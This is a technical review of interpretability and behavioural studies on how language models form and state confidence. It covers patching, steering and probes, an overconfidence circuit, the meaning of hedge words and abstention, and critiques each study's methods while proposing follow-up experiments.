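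In the patching experiment, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the input vectors of the answer tokens in 200 answers with high ratings, using averages from other questions. The ratings fell to the lowest category. Restoring the original state at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the state at the next token recovered none (−1.4%). For example, if a rating had fallen from 0.85 to 0.05, a 24.3% recovery would bring it back to 0.24. Restoring the state at the final colon in late layers recovered almost everything, as expected, because the model produces the rating directly from that state.

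Kumaran and colleagues also tried mean ablation, replacing the state at the line break with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials. This partly disrupted the ratings, most strongly at layer 25, while the same change at the next token had no effect. Averaging removes what was specific to the trial, but the result doesn't represent medium confidence. Because the disruption was only partial, some of the same information must have been available elsewhere, perhaps because later tokens had already received it in earlier layers.

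Patching doesn't show whether the state at the line break carries confidence or only the answer, from which later layers could compute confidence. Kumaran and colleagues therefore swapped states between questions. Inserting a state from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, and the reverse swap raised it. Both shifts peaked at layer 26 and were larger than those from swaps between trials with the same confidence. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the state carries confidence itself and not just content that correlates with it.

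The control doesn't fully support that conclusion. It matched trials by the length of the question and answer, but low-confidence trials probably also had more obscure questions. A state that represented obscurity could also lower the rating in its new setting. Matching trials by the model's empirical accuracy would be a stricter test.

To trace the route, Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention in 12 layers at a time, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9.

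| Blocked route | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|
| From the final colon to the line break | About 21% |
| From the line break to the answer | About 20% |
| From the final colon to the question and answer | About 10% |
| From the final colon to the token after the line break (control) | About 10% |

Blocking the line break's access to the answer mattered most in layers 22 to 28, while blocking the colon's access to the line break mattered most in layers 30 to 36. This again suggests that information moves from the answer to the line break and then to the colon. The third row counts against the idea that the model computes confidence at the colon directly from the question and answer.

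But most ratings stayed the same under each of these blocks. With the longer prompt, blocking the colon's access to the line break had no effect, probably because information could also pass through the more than 100 tokens of instructions between them. When Kumaran and colleagues stopped every later token from attending to the line break, 20% of ratings changed. They describe storage at the line break as the dominant mechanism, but not the only one.

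They also report that their interventions kept hidden states within the natural variation between trials, but this isn't quite true of the stronger steering. At the line break, the steered states had cosines of 0.992 and 0.994 with the original states, whereas 90% of natural pairs had cosines between 0.998 and 1.000. However, steering moved the next token's state about as far without affecting ratings, so unusual states alone don't explain the results.

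The main pattern also appeared with ratings from 0 to 100, with mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in Qwen2.5 7B, where steering had a weaker effect. In Magistral, a reasoning model, patching and swapping at the line break worked, but ablation there had no more effect than ablation at the next token. Probes found confidence information throughout Magistral's reasoning, especially near the end, so the model could have used that information instead of what was at the line break.

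Kumaran and colleagues conclude that models compute confidence automatically as they answer. The experiments don't clearly show that this is automatic, because the prompt began by announcing a question and an answer that the model had given earlier, which could itself lead the model to evaluate the answer. Showing only a question and answer before the line break would test whether the same state forms without that introduction.

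### What the state after the answer contains

Stated confidence might simply reflect how probable the model found the words of its answer. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues predicted the ratings from six measures of the answer's token log-probabilities: their mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together these explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Adding the hidden state at the line break in layer 40 explained another 38%:

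variance explained only by the state = 0.48 − 0.10 = 0.38

A probe reads confidence most easily at layer 40, well after layers 21 to 25, where steering worked best.

Kumaran and colleagues interpret the extra 38% as evidence of a "richer evaluation" of how well the answer fits the question. The figure shows that ratings depend on more than token probabilities, but the other influences could be the topic, the question's difficulty or a habit of giving certain ratings. Stated confidence was still a worse guide to correctness than the average log-probability, separating right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

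A null result gives further evidence that the ratings aren't a direct readout of the answer's probability. The model chooses the first token of its answer from the hidden state at the token just before it. Steering, patching and ablating that token had no effect on the ratings. A probe could still explain about 20% of the variance in stated confidence from this token, compared with about 75% at the line break. (This analysis chose its ridge penalty differently, which may be why 75% is higher than the 48% above.)

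The null result doesn't cover every state involved in producing the answer. When an answer has several tokens, the states at earlier answer tokens determine the later ones. Steering at the first answer token also had no effect, but steering at the last one did. Kumaran and colleagues left the last answer token out of most tests because its state also represents part of the answer, which makes any effect hard to interpret.

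The study's experiments can't show what causes a model to write hedges such as "maybe" or "probably". Kumaran and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check the answers, most of which were only a few tokens long, and it found no hedges. The steering vectors therefore don't simply represent hedging words. The model's state at the line break also can't influence a hedge in the answer, because the model has already written the answer by then.

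### Features that produce "might" and "could"

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, tested hedges directly in Qwen3-4B using 450 short stories, such as one about a stamp hidden in one of three cases. If the story rules out two cases, the model should say that the stamp "is" in the third. If it rules out only one, the model should say that the stamp "might" be in either of the other two.

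The researchers changed the model's computation using transcoders, small networks that imitate an MLP layer with separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. They chose 20 features that were more active in the uncertain stories and that made the model more likely to output "might" and "could". Amplifying these features to 2.5 times their normal strength corrected the model's output in 32 of the 34 uncertain stories where it had wrongly sounded certain. Suppressing them in stories where the model had hedged correctly reduced correct hedging from 99% to 0%. Changing random features had no effect.

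Some of this success was likely in advance, because Mazzaccara and colleagues had chosen features that favoured those words. A better test is whether the features also affect other expressions of uncertainty. Tripling the features' strength changed 30 of 82 wrongly definite answers into abstentions when the model could answer "I don't know". But when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, the same change moved only 1 of 241 overconfident ratings below 5.

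The model gave the rating 5 an average probability of 0.95 in those overconfident cases, so only a very large push could have changed the rating. Hedges and numerical ratings may therefore still share a mechanism, but researchers can't assume that a direction for one will control the other. The uncertainty in these stories comes from information missing from the text, and the features might work differently when a model fails to recall a fact.

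### A circuit for overconfident ratings

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that produce high confidence in wrong answers. Their main experiments used Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B:

1. Ask the model a question, then ask it to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 99. Keep only the wrong answers.
2. Replace the wrong answer with the true one and leave the rest of the conversation unchanged.
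3. Measure how much this changes the model's preference for high ratings over low ones.
4. Keep the cases in which the model was confident in its wrong answer and the true answer sharply reduced that preference.
5. Estimate how much each connection between components contributed to the difference.

They measured the preference with logits, the values h · u(y) that the model turns into next-token probabilities:

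D = mean logit of {70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 99} − mean logit of {0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30}

The formula uses the first token of each number. Subtracting one mean from the other cancels any change that affects all the logits equally. On PopQA, changes in D correlated with changes in the stated rating at 0.82 in Qwen and 0.73 in Llama, so D is a reasonable substitute for the rating.

Testing hundreds of thousands of connections one by one would take too long, so Zhao and colleagues estimated each one's contribution:

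contribution ≈ (output after wrong answer − output after true answer) × slope of D

The slope is how much D changes per unit of change in the receiving component's input, measured for a small change. A single slope can be misleading in a nonlinear network, so they averaged it over five steps between the two prompts. If a component's output is 3 after the wrong answer and 1 after the true one, and the average slope is 0.5, the connection contributes about (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1 to D.

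They then checked the estimates by removing the 3,000 highest-scoring connections, less than 0.6% of the total. This eliminated 74 to 79% of D, the preference for high ratings, across the two models and two question sets. In Qwen on PopQA, D fell from 10.05 to 2.13. These percentages don't measure the share of overconfident answers corrected. Removing 3,000 other connections from the same layers as a control would help show how much of the drop comes from general damage to the model.

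The most important components were mainly MLPs in layers 24 to 35 in Qwen, and a mixture of MLPs and attention heads in Llama. In Qwen, eight of the top ten components on PopQA were also in the top ten on both other question sets. The effects of the ten PopQA components overlapped, since their individual reductions in D added up to about 20.3, but ablating all ten together reduced D by only 8.5. Weakening the top components also improved calibration on whole question sets, so their effect is not limited to the selected cases.

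Replacing an answer changes its wording and length as well as its truth, so Zhao and colleagues tried other replacements in Qwen2.5 3B on PopQA. In one example, the model had given Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect".

| Replacement | Example | Average change in D | Top ten components shared with the main circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | Politician | −8.50 | 10 |
| Same answer in other words | Political leader | −8.24 | 9 |
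| Plausible wrong answer | Priest | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated text of similar length | Board game | −8.68 | 7 |

The true answer reduced D about as much as the false ones did. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit responds to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether that answer is correct.

This conclusion depends heavily on how they selected the cases. They kept questions on which the model was confident in a wrong answer and became much less confident when the true answer replaced it. On such questions, the model may give the true answer as little probability as it gives "priest". A model that compared every answer with its own mistaken information would produce much the same table. Its ratings on these questions would respond to its own evidence but not to the truth.

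Zhao and colleagues' main search excluded questions on which the true answer raised confidence. When they searched those questions separately, none of the top ten components matched the main circuit's. The model may therefore have other components that respond to correctness, which a search restricted to confident mistakes would miss.

### Uncertainty and factual recall

Zhao and colleagues also compared the confidence circuit with the one that produces the factual answer. The two circuits shared only three of their top ten components, and their connection scores were almost unrelated (a cosine of 0.004). This seems to conflict with *SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which had concluded that uncertainty and factual recall largely share the same circuits.

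They instead measured uncertainty by training a probe on eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters to predict the share of 32 sampled answers that would be correct. The probe read the last layer's state at the end of the question, before the model answered. The models didn't state any confidence.

In one test, Teplica and colleagues replaced the tokens naming a question's subject with zeros, then restored one hidden state at a time. Let m be the probability of the correct answer's first token and p the probe's output. If recall and uncertainty share a circuit, restoring a state should bring back the same fraction of both:

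(m_restored − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted) = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

For example, a state that brings p halfway back should also bring m halfway back. In most cases, this prediction explained more than 60% of the variance in m.

In another test, Teplica and colleagues set the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time to zero. Layers that mattered for accuracy also tended to matter for the probe. This relationship was stronger than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and question set, although the median share of variance explained was only 33%. For the chance baseline, they shuffled attention layers and MLP layers separately, so the result doesn't just reflect a difference between the two types. But zeroing an early or late MLP layer can damage a model's ability to write coherent text, which could change both measures for unrelated reasons.

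Some overlap is also likely because the probe was trained to predict accuracy from the hidden state just before the answer, so anything that destroys the recalled fact should affect it. The results indicate where the information comes from, but not whether the model uses it to rate its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues found that changing Gemma 3's state just before the answer had no effect on its ratings. Teplica and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with Zhao and colleagues', because a model could hold information about its likely accuracy in its recall circuits and still produce its ratings mostly in other circuits.

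### Self-evaluation or insensitivity to correctness?

Kumaran and colleagues call stated confidence a form of "sophisticated self-evaluation", while Zhao and colleagues describe a circuit that hardly responds to correctness. Their experiments differed in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

| | Self-evaluation | Insensitivity to correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B |
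| Cases | Answers with high and low ratings | Confident wrong answers for which the true answer lowered confidence |
| Rating | One of ten categories with probability ranges | A number from 0 to 99 |
| Answer | Quoted in the prompt as the model's earlier answer | Placed in the model's own turn of the conversation |
| Main place of intervention | The line break after the answer | The last token before the rating |

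Model size is probably not the whole explanation, because both groups also tested Qwen2.5 7B and each found its own pattern in it, although Zhao and colleagues used only the 3B version for the answer replacements. The prompt's wording has some influence. When Zhao and colleagues tried three other wordings of the confidence request, six to eight of the top ten components stayed the same, but the average drop in D ranged from 3.35 to 10.63.

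The selection of cases probably matters most. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025), Qwen3-8B often accepted several answers that couldn't all be true, and its total confidence across competing answers tended to be higher on questions it had got wrong. Zhao and colleagues' selection would exclude a question if the model accepted the true answer as readily as its own.

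Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, trained two probes on Gemma 4 31B's internal state just after the answer. One predicted whether the model would later stand by its answer, with an AUROC of 0.94. The other predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC of only 0.66. The probes' directions were almost perpendicular. The state may therefore contain a "self-evaluation" that is only loosely related to whether the answer is correct.

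Behavioural tests also suggest that models' confidence responds only weakly to correctness. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) asked five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to rate their confidence in answers, without saying who had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models rated correct answers only 0.056 higher than plausible wrong ones. They rated both answers equally in 46% of pairs and the wrong answer higher in 22%. But answers taken from unrelated questions averaged only 0.183, so the models responded to the content of the answers. The models rated their own wrong answers about as high as the correct ones.

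### An experiment that could decide

The most informative comparison would be between right and wrong answers that the same model gives to the same question. Suppose a model answers "Leeds" in 20 of 50 samples and "Bradford" in another 20, and only one is right. The model produced both answers itself and equally often, so neither the source of an answer nor its frequency can explain a difference in confidence. The researcher should also match the answers' log-probabilities. The answers should stay in the model's own wording, because Kim and Kang found that replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with another changed confidence by 0.114, about twice the difference between right and wrong answers.

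For each pair, the researcher would calculate

level = (confidence in right answer + confidence in wrong answer) / 2

gap = confidence in right answer − confidence in wrong answer

If the circuit that Zhao and colleagues found only inflates confidence, removing it should lower the level of confidence and leave the gap unchanged. If the state at the line break contains an evaluation that tracks correctness, the gap should be positive, and replacing that state with its average should shrink the gap. Swapping the states between the two answers should reverse at least part of the gap. Any swap also transfers information about the answer's content, so the researcher could swap states between two wrong answers to the same question as a control.

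The model's ratings might instead depend on its own evidence, whether or not that evidence is right. To test this, the researcher could add questions where the model gives a wrong answer more often than the right one. If confidence is higher for the more frequent answer on those questions, and the gap is near zero for matched pairs, the ratings track the model's evidence rather than correctness.

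Qwen2.5 7B is a good first model to test because both patterns have already appeared in it. The researcher should use both kinds of prompt and avoid selecting questions by how confidence responds to the true answer. Repeating the test on the 3B models and Gemma 3 27B would show whether model size matters. The experiment also needs enough questions to detect a small gap. If the gap varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.3, detecting an average gap of 0.056 with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level takes about 225 questions. With 50 questions, the test would fail to detect it roughly three times out of four.

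## Whether expressed uncertainty follows the model's accuracy

A model can respond to steering along a hedging direction and still hedge on the wrong questions. To check whether it hedges where it is likely to be wrong, researchers compare its hedges and confidence ratings on each question with its sampled answers and the correct answer. On short factual questions, hedging usually follows both to some degree, but numerical ratings often follow them only weakly.

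### Hedging and disagreement among samples

Ji and colleagues measured expressed uncertainty and semantic entropy on the same questions before steering anything. They told the models to hedge when unsure, so the results describe hedging on request. The correlations varied widely:

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
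| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. For the smaller Llama model, that share is about 35% on TriviaQA and less than 1% on PopQA.

Refusals explain part of the drop. For 31% of PopQA questions, the smaller Llama model refused to answer in every sample, compared with 1.4% for TriviaQA and 3.2% for NQ-Open. These consistent refusals have almost no semantic entropy but the highest possible expressed uncertainty. Suppose a model answers 40 questions consistently without hedging, answers 30 inconsistently with hedging, and refuses another 30 every time. If each measure is either 0 or 1, the correlation between them is 1 for the 70 answered questions but 0.53 for all 100.

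But refusals can't be the whole explanation. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B refused about equally often on PopQA (15% and 14%), yet their correlations were 0.15 and 0.59. The smaller Llama model's correlation also fell from TriviaQA to NQ-Open, though the model rarely refused consistently on either dataset.

Errors in measuring entropy also lower the correlation. When Ji and colleagues asked which horse won the 2013 Grand National, the sampled answers they printed all named Auroras Encore but disagreed about the jockey or the winning time. The semantic entropy was 1.83, close to the maximum of 2.30 for ten samples, although the model was consistent about what the question asked. If the errors in two measures are random and independent,

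observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

where a measure's reliability is the share of its variation that isn't error. If both reliabilities were 0.7, a true correlation of 0.84 would appear as 0.59. A researcher can estimate the random part of the error by computing each measure on two halves of the samples. This wouldn't catch the Grand National problem, because irrelevant details would inflate the entropy in both halves.

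### Hedging and wrong answers

Expressed uncertainty was also higher on average for incorrect responses than for correct ones in all 12 combinations of model and question set. For the smaller Llama model on TriviaQA, the averages were 0.50 for incorrect responses and 0.16 for correct ones. Mistral's were 0.19 and 0.04, so a listener would think even its incorrect responses were about 81% likely to be right. The averages for incorrect responses may include refusals, which would raise them.

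Ji and colleagues then tested whether expressed uncertainty helps to detect hallucinations, which they defined as wrong answers that aren't refusals. They fitted a logistic regression to semantic entropy, to expressed uncertainty and to both together. The scores are AUROCs:

| Model and questions | Entropy alone | Expressed uncertainty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.721 | 0.797 |
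| Llama 3.1 8B, NQ-Open | 0.653 | 0.540 | 0.660 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PopQA | 0.712 | 0.623 | 0.757 |
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 0.715 | 0.682 | 0.730 |
| Mistral 7B, NQ-Open | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.690 |
| Mistral 7B, PopQA | 0.660 | 0.711 | 0.738 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 0.722 | 0.728 | 0.747 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, NQ-Open | 0.567 | 0.619 | 0.624 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, PopQA | 0.534 | 0.757 | 0.754 |

Ji and colleagues conclude that adding expressed uncertainty to entropy improves detection in every model. For the smaller Llama model, it raised AUROC by only 0.005 on TriviaQA and 0.007 on NQ-Open. With 1,000 test questions, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.02. The standard error of the difference is smaller because both scores come from the same questions, but gains this small are still little evidence of an improvement. On all three datasets, this model's detection accuracy was slightly lower with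 both measures than with entropy alone.

To show that entropy and expressed uncertainty complement each other, their combination has to beat the better of the two alone. The largest such gain was 0.045, for Llama on PopQA. The largest gain over entropy alone was 0.22, for Qwen on PopQA, but expressed uncertainty alone did as well as the combination there.

Ji and colleagues also trained a probe on Llama's hidden states to predict whether expressed uncertainty was high, and used its output alone to detect hallucinations. The AUROC was 0.68 on TriviaQA but 0.36 on PopQA. A score below 0.5 means that more predicted hedging went with fewer hallucinations. Refusals affect the PopQA result because high expressed uncertainty there often means a refusal, and refusals are counted as correct behaviour rather than hallucinations.

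This probably also explains why the combination helped Llama most on PopQA. On a quarter of those questions, the model's most likely response was a refusal, but at least one sample gave an answer. Varied answers raise the entropy and make the response look like a hallucination, while the high expressed uncertainty identifies it as a refusal. Repeating the analysis on answered questions alone would show whether hedges help detect mistakes or mainly refusals.

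Some of the apparent confident mistakes weren't confident mistakes. For a question about the meaning of "fission", the reference answers were titles such as "Split (album)", so the grader rejected a correct definition. In another case, the model answered "Quinoline" at low temperature but gave the correct answer, quinine, in all ten samples at a temperature of 1. The entropy was 0 because the samples agreed, but the researchers graded the low-temperature answer.

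### Confidence ratings

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* compared stated confidence with two other signals, agreement among samples and a probe on the hidden states, in five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The questions came from PopQA, SimpleQA and two sets of mathematics problems. In the pooled results, the correlation between stated confidence and the other signals was only 0.086. The other two signals agreed moderately with each other in most cases.

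One reason is that the way of asking strongly affected the answer. The study asked for confidence in three ways:

- a number from 0 to 100
- one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea"
- a choice to answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass

The rank correlation was 0.13 between numerical ratings and labels, 0.25 between labels and choices to answer or pass, and −0.07 between numerical ratings and those choices. Of 15,000 numerical ratings, 13,121 were 90 or higher. A model that was really 90% sure would gain 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points on average by answering, yet the models passed on 27% of the questions with these high ratings. A finding that "stated confidence" doesn't track accuracy may therefore apply only to one question format.

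On 842 test questions for which all three signals were available, the study also compared them with correctness. Stated confidence here means the labels:

| Signal | Calibration error (ECE) | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The models were right on 28% of these questions, so a constant forecast of 28% would have a Brier score of 0.202. Stated confidence scored better, so it contained some information about correctness. But its low calibration error came mostly from staying near the average. After recalibration, stated confidence never exceeded 50% in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set. Agreement among samples had twice the calibration error of stated confidence, but also twice the resolution.

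*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that linear probes outperformed stated confidence in three domains. On factual recall and logical reasoning, the probes nearly halved the calibration error and raised AUROC by 0.09 to 0.15. AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked, so a wrong scale alone cannot explain the lower AUROC of the stated ratings. The ratings either lacked information that the hidden states contained or lost it through ties, for example if a model rated most answers 90 or 95.

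### Perpendicular directions can carry related information

Miao and Ungar attribute the gap to the model's failure to use information it already has. Their probes on Qwen2.5 7B explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence, but the cosine between the two probes' weight vectors stayed below 0.04 in every layer. They conclude that the model probably represents its chance of being right separately from the confidence it states.

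Random directions in this model's roughly 3,600 dimensions typically have a cosine of 1/√3,600, or 0.017, so values below 0.04 are close to chance. But perpendicular directions can still give scores that rise and fall together. Let w₁ and w₂ be the weight vectors and Σ the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how much each pair of coordinates varies together. The two scores are w₁ · h and w₂ · h. Their covariance is w₁ᵀΣw₂ and their variances are w₁ᵀΣw₁ and w₂ᵀΣw₂, so

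correlation = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

If hidden states varied equally in every direction, this would be the same as the cosine, but they don't.

Suppose a hidden state has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 9 and 1, and two scores are computed from it with weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). The vectors are perpendicular because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. But the covariance of the scores is 9 − 1 = 8 and each score has a variance of 9 + 1 = 10, so their correlation is 8/10 = 0.8. The scores are correlated because both depend mostly on the first coordinate, which varies more.

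A difference in means can give yet another cosine for the same two properties. It is roughly proportional to the covariance between the hidden states and the target, and if the target is exactly w · h, that covariance is Σw. With variances of 9 and 1 again:

| Weight vectors | Cosine of weights | Cosine of mean differences | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 0.98 | 0.8 |
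| (1, 3) and (1, −3) | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

In the second row, the probe weights point in nearly opposite directions and the mean differences point in similar directions, but the scores are uncorrelated, so neither cosine can replace the correlation. The example also shows how Miao and Ungar could find a cosine near 0 between probe weights but a cosine of up to +0.26 between mean differences for the same pair of properties.

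Noise makes small cosines even harder to interpret. If signal makes up only 10% of each weight vector's squared length and the rest is unrelated noise, a cosine of 0.4 between the signal parts becomes about 0.04 between the full vectors. If two accuracy probes trained on separate halves of the questions are also nearly perpendicular, a small cosine between accuracy and confidence probes is little evidence that the model represents the two differently. Miao and Ungar's two probes also came from different prompts, one asking only for an answer and the other only for a rating, so their weights were fitted to different sets of hidden states.

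### Comparing whole subspaces

Comparing only one vector per property could miss a relationship between the properties. In an appendix, Miao and Ungar therefore found ten directions for each property and compared the resulting subspaces in four ways, this time using matched hidden states.

One test measured the angles between the subspaces. The average ranged from 76.0° to 79.6° across layers, compared with 79.1° for random subspaces. The smallest angle was about 57°, in layer 3 (a cosine of 0.55). Like the cosine, these angles ignore how much the hidden states vary along each axis. Ten directions may also be too many, since Cho and colleagues predicted correctness best with 2 to 8. Irrelevant directions would pull the average angle towards the random value even if the important ones overlapped.

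The other tests used the data as well as the geometry, so they are stronger evidence:

- The highest correlation between any combination of five accuracy directions and any combination of five confidence directions was 0.40, and it was 0.23 to 0.36 in most layers.
- After the researchers removed all ten accuracy directions, a confidence probe kept 96 to 99% of the variation it had explained. In the reverse test, an accuracy probe kept 72 to 96%.
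- The directions for one property explained at most 5.6% of the variation in the other.

The last figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24. Together, these results support the claim that the two signals are weakly related, but not the stronger claim that they are independent. Losing up to 28% of the explained variation in accuracy is also not negligible. On their own, the accuracy directions in this analysis explained only 17 to 28% of the variation, well below the 55% in the main experiment. They therefore captured only part of the signal, and the overlap could be larger than these tests detected.

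A regression can answer the question more directly by testing whether one signal improves predictions that already use the other. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) called two probes geometrically independent after comparing their weight vectors, but it also ran this kind of test. It used four measures to predict whether a model's second attempt at a question would be correct: the model's stated confidence, its verdict on its first answer, the probability of that answer's words, and an estimate of how reliably it could recall the fact. Adding a probe on the model's state after the first answer raised AUROC from 0.915 to 0.934, so the probe carried information that the four measures lacked, regardless of its angle to any other probe.

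*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* similarly tested whether internal confidence is separate from stated confidence. Hidden states just before the answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in a calibrated measure of internal confidence. Most of this (27 and 45 percentage points, respectively) was variation that the other confidence measure couldn't explain. But the same states weren't a good guide to accuracy, since they distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59.

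The simplest test of Miao and Ungar's claim is the correlation between stated confidence and empirical accuracy across questions, which doesn't require hidden states. If that correlation were high, nearly perpendicular weights wouldn't show that stated confidence fails to reflect the model's internal information about its accuracy.

### Does reasoning contaminate confidence?

Miao and Ungar also compared two prompts, one asking the model to rate its confidence without solving the problem and the other asking it to do both. For each prompt, they computed one difference-in-means vector for confidence and another for accuracy. With the rating-only prompt, the cosine between the two vectors peaked at +0.26 in layer 21. With the joint prompt, the cosine was negative in every layer and reached −0.63 in layer 15. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that solving a problem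 disturbs the model's assessment of its confidence.

The joint prompt printed in their appendix doesn't fit that explanation, because it has the model rate its confidence before solving the problem step by step. They also report taking hidden states from the end of the prompt throughout, before the model has written any reasoning. If the printed prompt and the position are correct, something else must have reversed the cosine.

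The instruction to solve the problem could change the hidden states, perhaps because the model is already preparing a solution. The prompts also end differently, the rating-only one with "Confidence:" and the joint one with instructions for formatting the answer. The features of the problem that most affect the hidden state may differ between these two points. For instance, if long problems produced higher ratings but lower accuracy, a strong length feature would make the two mean differences point in opposite directions.

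A negative cosine also doesn't show that the model gave higher ratings to problems it was more likely to get wrong. Showing that would require a negative correlation between the ratings and accuracy under the joint prompt.

A researcher could test whether reasoning distorts the ratings by using two prompts that ask for both a solution and a rating, differ only in which comes first, and end with the same token. If it does, the ratings should follow accuracy less closely when they come after the solution. Existing evidence on hidden states suggests the opposite. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* found that probes had lower calibration error on states after the solution than before it, throughout most of the network. The ratings could still get worse while the hidden states became more informative, so the experiment would need to measure both.

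### What a model means by "probably"

The studies above score hedges by how people would interpret them. Liu and Cohan instead asked whether models use hedges consistently in their own way. They defined a hedge's *marker internal confidence* as the model's average confidence in the sentences where it uses that hedge:

marker internal confidence of E = Σ conf(s) / number of sentences containing E

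The sum runs over the sentences s that contain E. conf(s) comes from checking whether 20 other samples contradict s, so it measures agreement among samples rather than accuracy. If a model used "probably" in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the value for "probably" would be 0.7.

Liu and Cohan calculated these values for 13 models on 11 datasets. To test how well the values generalised, they used each hedge's value from one set of questions to predict the model's confidence in new sentences with that hedge. Depending on the model, the average error was 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 on other datasets. For every model, the error was higher on other datasets.

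Part of the results for Qwen3-32B shows why:

| Hedge | SimpleQA | PopQA | TruthfulQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| might | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Agreement depends more on the dataset than on the hedge. Answers with "possibly" on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, show more agreement than answers with "probably" on PopQA. A reader who learned how the model uses each word on one kind of question would therefore misjudge it on another.

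The values for different hedges were also close together within each dataset. Liu and Cohan measured their spread as the standard deviation divided by the mean, which averaged 0.08 to 0.29 depending on the model. The models' confidence in individual sentences generally covered the whole range from 0 to 1, so the hedges could have been further apart. Telling four of the models that they had excellent awareness of their own uncertainty reduced the spread in all four, for example from 0.29 to 0.13 in Llama 3.1 8B.

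Within one dataset, a small error in predicting a model's confidence from its hedges doesn't prove that the hedges are informative. If the model's confidence is near 0.9 on almost every science question, always predicting 0.9 gives a small error whatever words the model uses. Comparing the prediction error with and without the hedges would show how much they add.

Most models distinguish hedged from unhedged sentences more consistently across datasets than they distinguish one hedge from another. When Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a marker, the average rank correlation between datasets was at least 0.68 in 11 of the 13 models. When they left out unhedged sentences, the correlation fell in 11 models, including from 0.88 to 0.27 in Qwen3-32B and from 0.76 to 0.03 in Gemini 3 Flash. It rose from 0.68 to 0.80 in Llama 3.3 70B and barely changed in Qwen3-1.7B.

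The models were told to give a "hedged answer", so they may have hedged even when they were sure, which would blur these distinctions. Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "likely" that the gas in fizzy drinks was carbon dioxide, and no sample contradicted it. Sentences that mainly express doubt are also hard to score. The same model wrote that it was "uncertain" whether a person was born in Belgrade, and the sentence received a confidence of 1.00. Other samples may not have contradicted it because they were equally unsure, in which case the score measures agreement that the birthplace is uncertain.

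Liu and Cohan also found that a hedge's value tended to be higher on datasets where the model was more accurate. The correlation exceeded 0.6 in seven models. They suggest that models could use a sense of task difficulty to express their confidence faithfully. But models generally give more consistent answers on easy datasets, so almost any word could show the same pattern. Calculating the value for a neutral word such as "the" would provide a baseline.

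### When a model declines to answer

Declining to answer is the most extreme way to express uncertainty, and it can also differ from what a probe finds. An informal 2026 experiment tested Llama 3.1 8B on 2,338 answerable questions and 1,031 unanswerable ones, such as questions about hypothetical or future events. A probe on the model's state at the end of the prompt distinguished the two kinds with 97.4% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each kind. But the model declined to answer only 24% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 27% of the answerable ones.

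The experimenters also projected the hidden states onto the difference between the two groups' means. On average, the unanswerable questions that the model answered lay further towards the unanswerable end than those it declined to answer (−1.82 against −1.47, with standard deviations of about 1.1). If this direction controlled abstention, the order should have been reversed.

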